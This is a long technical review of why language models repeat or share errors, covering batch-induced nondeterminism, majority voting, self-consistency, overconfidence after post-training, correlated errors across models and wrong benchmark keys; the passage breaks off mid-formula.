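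The main work on why the same prompt can produce slightly different logits from one minute to the next is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses the order of its additions partly by the size of the batch, which changes with demand. A common earlier explanation was that a chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He pointed out that the calculations a language model normally uses to produce text don't depend on which processor finishes first, and that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a chip gives exactly the same result each time.

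Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens, then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 cases and "New York City" in 8, and differed further after that. When the researchers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that fixing the random seed, another common attempt to solve the problem, removes the randomness of sampling but not this variation.

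Such small differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the outputs of a very small Qwen2.5 model when it processed the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, always where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. With only two candidates, that means a probability split closer than about 51 to 49. In a test on school mathematics problems with a coarser number format, changes occurred at gaps of up to 0.5. Batching could therefore occasionally reverse a split of 0.55 to 0.45, which is a gap of 0.2, but a split of 0.95 to 0.05 is a gap of 2.9, far outside this range.

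Rare token changes add up over a long answer. *MarginGate* (2026) found that batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens in five models. In the mathematics test, fewer than 1% of tokens changed, but 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere.

Differences between runs at temperature 0 are therefore a poor substitute for sampling. They show that two tokens were nearly tied somewhere, but the choice may have been only between two ways of naming the same birthplace. The differences also aren't independent random draws. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same statistics with batches of 16, 32 and 64, and no differences when the texts were 512 tokens long. Identical answers may mean only that the server happened to do its additions in the same order each time.

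### Majority voting

A common way to use repeated runs is to sample several answers and return the most common one. Voting discards errors that differ from run to run, but like a low temperature, it amplifies whatever preference the model has. Suppose each run has a 60% chance of one particular wrong answer and a 40% chance of the right one. The majority of 25 runs is wrong whenever 13 or more are wrong, and the probability of that is

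sum of C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25 − k), for k from 13 to 25, or about 85%.

Here C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs are wrong. With 101 runs, the majority would be wrong about 98% of the time. For this question, a majority vote of 25 runs at temperature 1 is wrong about as often as a single answer at temperature 0.24. Voting makes the result more stable but doesn't correct it, just as averaging removes variance but leaves bias.

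The right answer can win a vote with less than half of the runs if the errors are spread across several wrong answers. If the right answer comes up in 40% of runs and three wrong answers come up in 20% each, a large enough vote will almost always be right. In the earlier example with three ways to start a problem, voting at temperature 1 would produce the right answer even though the model is always wrong at temperature 0. Voting fails when a single wrong answer is more common than the right one.

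On hard questions, a model often repeats the same wrong answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers from each of two small 2024 models to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a difficult part of the GPQA science test. Choosing the most common of the 64 answers, rather than taking a single answer, lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because most of the losses were small. A question that a model gets right in 10% of runs can lose at most 10 percentage points, while one that it gets right in 45% of runs can gain 55 if the errors are scattered. These models were wrong about two thirds of the time, so voting would reduce accuracy on a smaller proportion of questions for a model that does well on the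 test.

A more capable model can also repeat its errors on a test it finds hard. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), the majority answer from three Gemini runs scored 77.38 on questions about videos, slightly below the 78.54 of a single run. The same misreadings, such as counting one person twice because they appeared in two shots, occurred in at least two of the three runs.

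A majority vote is hard to improve on using the same samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried giving more weight to answers that looked more confident. Across 280 combinations of method, model and test, none was significantly better than a plain vote, and the weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time. Another limit is that the right answer is often missing from the samples (*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, 2026).

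### An audit of self-consistency

Self-consistency is the share of a model's sampled answers that match its most common answer. Many systems use it as a measure of confidence and accept an answer that the model repeats often enough. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested this assumption with 265,000 answers that 53 people collected for a graduate computer science course. Each person wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, which date from April 2025 and are well behind today's models.

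The table gives results for GPQA. A "result" is one runner's set of 50 answers to one question.

| Model | Average self-consistency | Results with self-consistency of 80% or more | Share of those that were wrong | Accuracy of majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 62% | 36% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 79% | 59% | 28% | 58% |
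| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 77% | 48% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of results, and 48% of those were wrong. It was more self-consistent than mini on the same questions but no more accurate. The runners sampled at temperature 1, so a low temperature cannot explain this consistency. More consistent answers were more often right for every model on both tests, but the correlation was weak. On GPQA it was weakest for GPT-4.1, at 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

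On AIME, GPT-4.1 was right less often (17%) and agreed with itself much less (46%). AIME questions have hundreds of possible answers, so wrong answers can vary more.

Ding also ran a smaller check on three Claude models from Anthropic, with 10 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, gave the same answer in at least 8 of its 10 samples on 88% of questions, and that answer was wrong on 36% of those. Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, and only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The pattern therefore continued past the models of 2025, although this sample is small and Anthropic has since released newer models.

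#### Do the same errors recur for different people?

Several runners tested many of the same questions with different prompts, so Ding could check whether confident errors depended on one person's wording. He counted a result as confidently wrong if self-consistency was at least 80% and no more than 30% of the answers were right. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, 50% of questions were confidently wrong for at least one runner, and 28% were confidently wrong for every runner who tested them. On a few questions, every runner got the same wrong letter in all 50 answers.

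This is good evidence that many of the errors were not caused by a single prompt. But the average question had only 2.5 runners and some had just one, so the "every runner" condition was often easy to meet. Some questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key. The runners didn't record exact model versions or dates, so their data show recurrence across people and prompts but not over time. In May 2026, Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions, using the dated April 2025 versions. GPT-4.1 was again more self-consistent than mini (89% against 82%), and both were right on 48% of questions.

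#### Is the preference for an answer or for a letter?

A model that always answers "C" may be responding to the option's content or to its letter. Ding put the options of 48 GPQA questions in two new random orders and sampled 50 answers for each order. GPT-4.1 settled on the same option under all the orders for 56% of questions, and mini for 35%. The accuracy of the majority answer fell from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 50% to 29% for mini. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of which option was there, compared with 25% for an even spread.

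Self-consistency on this test therefore comes partly from the layout of the options. Avoiding D can't by itself explain why accuracy fell, since the right answers were originally spread evenly over the four letters. With 48 questions, the fall may be partly chance. The change in the preferred option is the more useful result, because it means a wrong answer can recur in all 50 runs and still disappear when someone reorders the options.

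#### A fixed preference explains most of the agreement

If each session is an independent draw from fixed probabilities, those probabilities alone should predict how often wrong answers agree. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested this on Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026). For each question, they held out one runner's 50 answers and used the other runners' answers to estimate how often the model chose the right answer and each wrong one. They then simulated sets of 50 independent answers from these estimates, kept the sets in which a wrong answer was the most common, and compared their self-consistency with that of the held-out answers.

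On GPQA, the simulation reproduced between 81% and 93% of the observed agreement. A simpler null model that spreads errors evenly across the wrong options reproduced about half or less. So a stable preference for one wrong option on each question, plus chance, is enough to produce most of the agreement. On AIME, the simulation reproduced between 59% and 78%. The remainder disappeared when Zhang and colleagues let the preference vary between sets of answers. Such variation is plausible because each runner had written different prompts.

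They also collected new answers from five open models, using the same prompt throughout. In these answers, a fixed preference reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both tests, so an error can recur without anything carrying over from one session to the next. The results don't show where the preference comes from. It could be a false belief about science or a preference for a particular answer letter.

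### How post-training concentrates probability

Before post-training, models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). When a calibrated model assigns answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. Post-training tends to damage calibration even when it improves accuracy. One reason is that most tests score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

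Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, has a more direct effect. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that this training maximises expected reward instead of matching how often things occur in the data. If one choice gets slightly more reward than another, each update shifts probability towards it. After many updates, the model chooses it almost every time. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of the favoured choice by 1.1. A choice that starts at 55% will reach 99% after 50 updates.

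Training on rewards can teach a model to make the same error repeatedly, even when every reward is correct. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two kinds of problem, and a shortcut works on 55% of the problems and fails on the rest. Always using the shortcut earns more reward than using it 55% of the time, so training pushes the model towards always using it. The model becomes more accurate, but it makes the same error every time on the other 45%.

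Several experiments have measured this concentration, all on fairly small models. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model became more accurate but also more overconfident. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, through its published stages of training. Confident errors made up 1.16% of its answers after training on example answers, 2.79% after training on preferences between answers, and 3.83% after reinforcement learning. The last figure is 13.7 times the rate before post-training.

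Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a small model with a penalty that applied whenever its top two logits were too close together, regardless of whether the model was right. The share of answers that changed with batch size was 38.1%, compared with 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy on school mathematics was 33.1%, compared with 35.9%. Training can therefore make a model's answers more repeatable while making them slightly less accurate.

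Writing out reasoning also makes errors more alike. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning stage, so he could compare the two modes within the same trained model. He measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. It was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on GPQA, it rose from 65% to 77%. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning, so he repeated the analysis using only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice, and the difference remained.

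This didn't make voting less useful overall, because reasoning also cut the share of questions that most samples got wrong from 37% to 14%, which roughly offset the greater similarity of the remaining errors. But when a model does give a wrong answer after reasoning, asking again is less likely to produce a different answer.

### Commitment to early tokens

When a model reasons before answering, the random choices that matter happen well before it writes the answer. Bahuguna looked at runs in which Qwen2.5-7B gave something other than its most common answer. Even in these runs, the letter it wrote was typically more than 700 million times as probable as the next most likely one, because the reasoning had already settled the answer. High confidence at the final token therefore doesn't show that the model would reach the same answer in another session.

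A model continues from its own text, so an early mistake can influence what follows. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user provides it. A popular explanation of long, confidently wrong answers is that the model had the correct information but produced a wrong word too early, then generated the rest of the answer to support it.

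Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested this explanation in an experiment separate from their comparison of architectures. They put 200 questions about obscure facts to GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and the much smaller ALLaM-2-7B, all at temperature 0, and kept 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They cut each answer off at the first wrong fact and let the model continue from a replacement, which was the correct fact in one version and a different wrong fact in another. They also asked each question again by itself in a new session. Two people then counted the errors after the replacement without knowing which version they were reading.

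Inserting the correct fact reduced the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%, but inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well, so the reduction isn't strong support for the popular explanation. Among the 97 cases in which the model continued after both replacements, 45.4% had later errors after the correct fact and 39.2% after the wrong one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). When Sadi and colleagues asked for the fact by itself, the models got it right in only 2 of the 111 cases.

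The claim that the models knew the truth is wrong for these questions. If the correct fact had helped by letting the models use knowledge they already had, it should have helped more than a false one, and the models should have been able to give it when asked directly. The model knew the correct fact in only one of the 50 answers where that fact removed every later error.

Commitment itself may also not explain all of the fall from 92.5% to 48.1%. Sadi and colleagues kept only answers in which a model built at least one further claim on the wrong fact, but a new continuation need not build on the replacement at all, so some of the fall may come from how they chose the answers. They acknowledge that some of the later errors may have been separate inventions unrelated to the first. Any replacement may also interrupt the particular story the model was telling. The experiment can't distinguish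 between these explanations.

It has two further limits. ALLaM-2-7B, the weakest of the three models, supplied 72 of the 111 cases. The direct questions also used temperature 0, where a model can score zero even if it gives the right answer a probability of 0.45. But most of the wrong answers were probably not that close, because the change of wording moved only two of them towards the right answer.

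The result doesn't extend to every question. Zhang et al. (2024), a different group from the one that re-analysed Ding's data, designed the original version of this experiment around facts that the models did know. They found that models defended an early wrong answer with claims they rejected when asked about them separately. Models that left out minus signs in subtraction also had the right information internally. Each kind of error needs its own test of whether the model "knew" the right answer, and a fluent defence of a wrong answer is not evidence either way.

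## How often do different models make the same error?

Researchers measure shared errors by giving several models the same questions and counting how often two or more give the same wrong answer. Nearly every large comparison finds more shared errors than chance would produce, and models released in 2026 also tend to fail on the same questions. The size of the excess is less certain because it depends on how researchers calculate the rate expected by chance, and several well-known figures use a baseline that is too low.

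### Measuring shared error

Raw agreement, the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, mostly reflects accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two unrelated models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions, because both will be right on that many. For two unrelated models with 50% accuracy, the minimum is 25%.

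Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and each model gets 80 right. Both are right on 70 questions, both are wrong on 10, and only one is right on the other 20. On 6 of the 10 questions that both get wrong, they choose the same wrong option.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (70 + 6)/100 | 0.76 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 6/10 | 0.60 |
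| Error consistency | (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) | 0.38 |
| CAPA | (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) | 0.31 |

The simplest measure is how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, but it ignores how often both are wrong. Two models score 1 if they are both wrong on only one question and choose the same option on it.

Error consistency does the reverse. It measures whether two models fail on the same questions and ignores which wrong answers they give:

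k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp), with c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Here c_obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. This is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, applied to right and wrong marks. Unrelated models would score 0, and models that succeed and fail on exactly the same questions score 1. Many studies instead report the ordinary correlation between the marks, which gives the same number when the two models are equally accurate.

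Goel and colleagues designed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, to take account of which answers the models choose and how much probability they give them. The observed agreement is the average over questions of

Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o),

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. The expected agreement is

ā₁ā₂ + (1 − ā₁)(1 − ā₂) × average of 1/(n − 1),

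where ā is a model's average probability for the correct option and n is the number of options. CAPA is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by 1 minus the expected agreement. If a tester has only the chosen answers, each one counts as having a probability of 1.

CAPA combines two things in one number, how often models fail on the same questions and how often they choose the same wrong option. If the two models in the example never chose the same wrong option, their CAPA would still be 0.13, because they tend to be right on the same questions.

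Two models can score above zero on these measures without sharing a bias. Suppose both models always get half of the questions right, and each has an independent 60% chance of answering each remaining question correctly. Both are 80% accurate, and their error consistency is 0.25 only because some questions are harder than others.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

The usual baseline assumes that a model that gets a question wrong is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. With three wrong options, two independent models then match with probability 3 × (1/3)², or 1/3. But some wrong options are more tempting than others. If they attract 60%, 30% and 10% of wrong answers, two models that choose independently will match with probability

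0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

If two models have different preferences, the probability that they choose the same wrong option is the sum of the products of their preferences for each option. For example, a model with preferences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three wrong options will match one with preferences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 only 21% of the time. Average agreement well above 1/3 therefore shows that models tend to favour the same wrong options, but not why.

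A wrong option can be tempting because of a bias the models share, or because it would mislead almost anyone. In the second case, the models need have nothing special in common. But some options are tempting only to those who have learned a particular mistake. If a test offers 26 as an answer to 52 − 38, for example, it will attract pupils with the smaller-from-larger bug. Similarly, if two models find an option tempting because they learned from the same text, the temptation is the shared bias, and a baseline that subtracts it removes the effect the researcher is looking for. This distinction matters a great deal to someone looking for the cause of the errors, but hardly at all to someone who wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, since the second model repeats the wrong answer 46% of the time either way. Human answers to the same questions would help distinguish the cases,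 because a wrong option that most models choose and few people do would point to something the models share.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting options by using other models as the baseline. They ran 38 models five times on each question in ten sets of tests. For each pair, they took all pairings of runs in which at least one model was wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. The expected value is

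p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂) × h,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and h is the average chance that two wrong answers from the other 36 models match. In the 100-question example, both error rates are 0.2. If h is 0.46, the expected value is 0.051. The observed value is 6 out of 30, or 0.20, so the excess, scaled like kappa, is (0.20 − 0.051)/(1 − 0.051), or 0.16.

Real pairs had a similar excess, averaging 0.167 for the models whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for those whose writing was least alike. Tieman and Markou measured this similarity by compressing the models' answers to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts, since texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. Similarity in ordinary writing therefore gave some indication of how often two models would share errors on tests.

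Each pair's baseline comes from the other models, so if all 38 models prefer the same wrong option, the baseline already includes that preference and it doesn't add to the excess. The formula also uses each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't correct for some questions being hard for every model. The average excess is probably positive largely because models fail on the same questions.

### The large comparisons of 2025

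The 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found came from Helm, a public leaderboard with four-option questions. If models agreed only because some wrong options are more tempting than others, the most popular wrong option would have to attract about 75% of wrong answers on a typical question, assuming the other two shared the rest equally. Their second dataset, from a Hugging Face leaderboard, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, over 80% of which have ten options. Average agreement there was 42.3%, compared with the 12.7% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face exceeded the random baseline, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

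Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how agreement varies with the characteristics of each pair of models. On Helm, accuracy mattered most. For two models from different companies, predicted agreement is 0.52 if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average and 0.74 if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 0.02. On Hugging Face, predicted agreement is 0.39 for the less accurate pair and 0.45 for the more accurate pair, while coming from the same company adds 0.07 and having the same base architecture adds 0.08. These characteristics explain 61% of the variation between pairs on Helm and 34% on Hugging Face.

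Some pairs of models were almost duplicates, so they don't count as two independent pieces of evidence. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Goel and colleagues found a similar link with accuracy. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate groups had higher CAPA, both on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. They concluded that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as capabilities increase.

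This may be partly because stronger models fail on a different set of questions. Suppose every model picks the same wrong option on 10 questions out of 100 and spreads its other errors randomly and evenly over three wrong options. Two weak models that both miss 40 further questions will, on average, give the same wrong answer on (10 + 40/3)/50, or 47%, of the questions they both miss. For two strong models that both miss only 5 further questions, the figure is (10 + 5/3)/15, or 78%. The strong models agree more often because they make fewer random errors, although all the models share the same bias.

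Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain their result and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a question can be hard without having a tempting wrong answer. If no option looks plausible, models will guess, and their errors will be spread across the options. CAPA's baseline assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly, so it counts agreement on a tempting wrong option as similarity between the models.

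### Results for 2026 models

In his smaller check on three Claude models, Ding also compared their answers with GPT-4.1's on 46 GPQA questions. He used each model's most common answer over repeated runs. For his null model, he shuffled which wrong answers went with which questions while keeping each model's overall mix of letters. This corrects for a preference for particular letters, but not for tempting wrong options on particular questions.

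| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by shuffling | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

The excess is unlikely to be due to chance for Haiku and Sonnet, but the evidence for Opus is weaker. The models gave the shared wrong answers consistently, with GPT-4.1 giving them in about 85% of its runs and the Claude models in about 78% of theirs. All four models got 6 of the 46 questions wrong. On one of these, every model chose D but the answer key gives B, which could mean a shared error or a faulty key.

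The best evidence on newer models comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with the dataset's labels. With only two options, two wrong answers always match, so the problem of tempting options doesn't arise. On 400 pairs of responses from the RewardBench dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. Two models that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs if their errors were independent, and on about 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

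When Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between the Gemini models. Using a different company's model therefore did not reduce shared error in this test. Between these leading models and five small open ones, the correlation was only 0.07.

They also adjusted for how difficult each pair of responses was, and the average correlation among the leading models rose only from 0.465 to 0.467. But they measured difficulty by how often the small open models failed, which had almost no relation to the leading models' errors, so the adjustment could not have made much difference.

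Wrong labels are a more serious alternative explanation. If two models each picked the better response 96% of the time, with independent mistakes, and 5% of the labels were wrong, both would score 91.4% and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.51. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels, which raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used the small open models, which were only about 63% accurate. Wrong labels would account for a much larger share of the apparent errors of a model that is rarely wrong. The correlation of 0.56 is therefore good evidence that the leading models' answers differ from the labels on the same items, but weaker evidence that the models make the same mistakes.

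Programs can check answers to mathematics problems without another model's opinion, although they still depend on the answer key. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) used only automatic checks of this kind in its main tests. Among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correlation of errors was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Errors were slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families (0.53 against 0.46 on the easier tests, and 0.40 against 0.38 on MMLU-Pro).

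Chen also shows that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often the whole group fails together. Suppose three models answer four questions and each gets two wrong. If the first model misses questions 1 and 2, the second misses 1 and 3, and the third misses 1 and 4, all three miss question 1. If the third model misses 2 and 3 instead, no question is missed by all three. In both cases, each pair of models shares exactly one error, and the correlation between their errors is zero.

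When Chen expanded the group to 67 models, all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from a mathematics test called MATH-500. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all of them would fail on about 2%. The excess could come from a few problems that defeat every model for a common reason. But 17 problems is a small sample, and models that fail on the same problem may give different wrong answers.

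### Ratings and forecasts

When models give numbers instead of choosing options, researchers often measure shared error by the correlation of the models' residuals, where a residual is the model's number minus the reference value. For their third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and used their own ratings of 450 of the 1,800 combinations as reference values. The residuals of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65.

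*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether different models make the same errors in forecasting. Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model, all well behind today's models. He measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after he removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concluded that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise added.

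A correlation of 0.77 looks very high, but zero is the wrong baseline. Both residuals contain the same outcome, and subtracting the same number from two unrelated forecasts makes the results correlated. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently pick numbers around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, on questions that turn out yes half of the time. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and the variance of each forecast is 0.01, so their residuals have a correlation of

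0.25/(0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96.

Spiro compares his figure with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters, but these come from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions. Comparing the models' forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no would keep the shared outcome from affecting the correlation. The résumé result has the same weakness, because both residuals contain the same human rating and any error in it.

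Spiro's data contain better evidence of a shared error. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by an average of 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), another study of older models, avoids most of the baseline problem by marking each answer right or wrong. It had GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model decide how prediction-market questions had turned out. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

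### Code audits with little overlap

A code audit in November 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security firm Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three open-source software packages for vulnerabilities. Of the 121 distinct potential issues they flagged, 100 came from only one model, 20 from two, and one from all three.

Each model ran only once, so the differences between models may just be differences between runs. Suppose one model, run three times, has a 17% chance of flagging any particular issue on each run. Of 121 issues flagged at least once, it would flag about 99 once (82%), 20 twice (17%) and 1 three times (1%), which is almost exactly Echo's result. The overlap alone therefore cannot show that the three models differ, though this match doesn't show that they are interchangeable either.

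Unlike the other studies, the audit also counts flagged issues, which may or may not be errors. Many of the 121 issues may not be real vulnerabilities, since Echo tested only those that a model rated High or Critical. For each of the 100 issues that only one model flagged, the other two models made the same error if the vulnerability is real, but didn't share the first model's error if it is a false alarm. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities all three missed.

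Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings with Public Models* reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each found two known bugs, one in FreeBSD and one in Botan, in all three runs. Opus also found a known bug in OpenBSD in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. This looks like a stable difference between the models, although if three successes were spread at random over the six runs, all three would go to the same model one time in ten. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* found that four models tended to catch different kinds of vulnerability. Models can therefore share many errors on test questions and still find different bugs in a large codebase, where there are far more places to look.

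### Similar answers that are not errors

Models also resemble each other on requests that have no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", to advertise an iPhone case.

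None of this is a shared error, because comparing time to a river is not a mistake. The similarity may be undesirable for someone who wants original writing, but it doesn't show that the same models would agree on a wrong answer. Tieman and Markou found no clear relationship between similarity of meaning in open-ended responses and shared errors on tests, after accounting for the models' accuracy.

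The similarity scores have a baseline problem too. The baseline was randomly paired responses to different requests, which scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will have a lot in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of their tests, Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs of responses to the same request scored above 0.8. Some convergence remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe that comparison as only a reference for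 the scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them mentioned a river. At that rate, two independent responses would both mention a river about 65% of the time. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and without human answers to the same request, nobody can say whether models do it more often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected language models had written most of them.

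## When does the test itself create the pattern?

A faulty test can make correct answers, random guesses or formatting habits look like a systematic failure. Repeating the test only makes the pattern look more certain, because the fault recurs on every run. Each kind of fault needs a separate control to rule it out.

### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key makes capable models seem to share a mistake and repeat it on every run. In one problem from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The answer is 240, but the key gives 150, as if Nancy ate only one a day. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports that a later multiple-choice test reused this problem, copied the wrong key and did not include 240 among the options. Failing a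 second benchmark may therefore add no evidence, because both may have the same wrong key.

Land and Bikel compared how 114 models answered about 21,000 questions. On 27 questions, every model that generates text gave an answer that differed from the key. They inspected these by hand and judged that the key was wrong for 22 questions and that the other five were matters of taste. All 27 questions asked which of several responses was best, so the proportion of bad keys may be lower in mathematics. Even so, the 17 MATH-500 problems that all 67 of Chen's models failed should be checked the same way.

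Searching for confident, repeated errors tends to turn up wrong answer keys. Suppose 3% of a test's keys are wrong, and a strong model always makes the same mistake on 2% of the correctly keyed questions and answers everything else correctly. Wrong keys then account for 0.03/(0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02), or 61%, of its consistent failures. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test on long documents, took its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on, because label errors concentrate there. Wrong keys also affect scores on difficult tests. According to *HLE-Verified* (2026), correcting Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, raised the scores of eight leading models by 7 to 10 points on average.

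Comparing many models can help to locate bad keys. On a sound question, stronger models choose the keyed answer more often than weaker ones, while on a badly keyed question they choose it less often. Land and Bikel described each question by the curve

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)),

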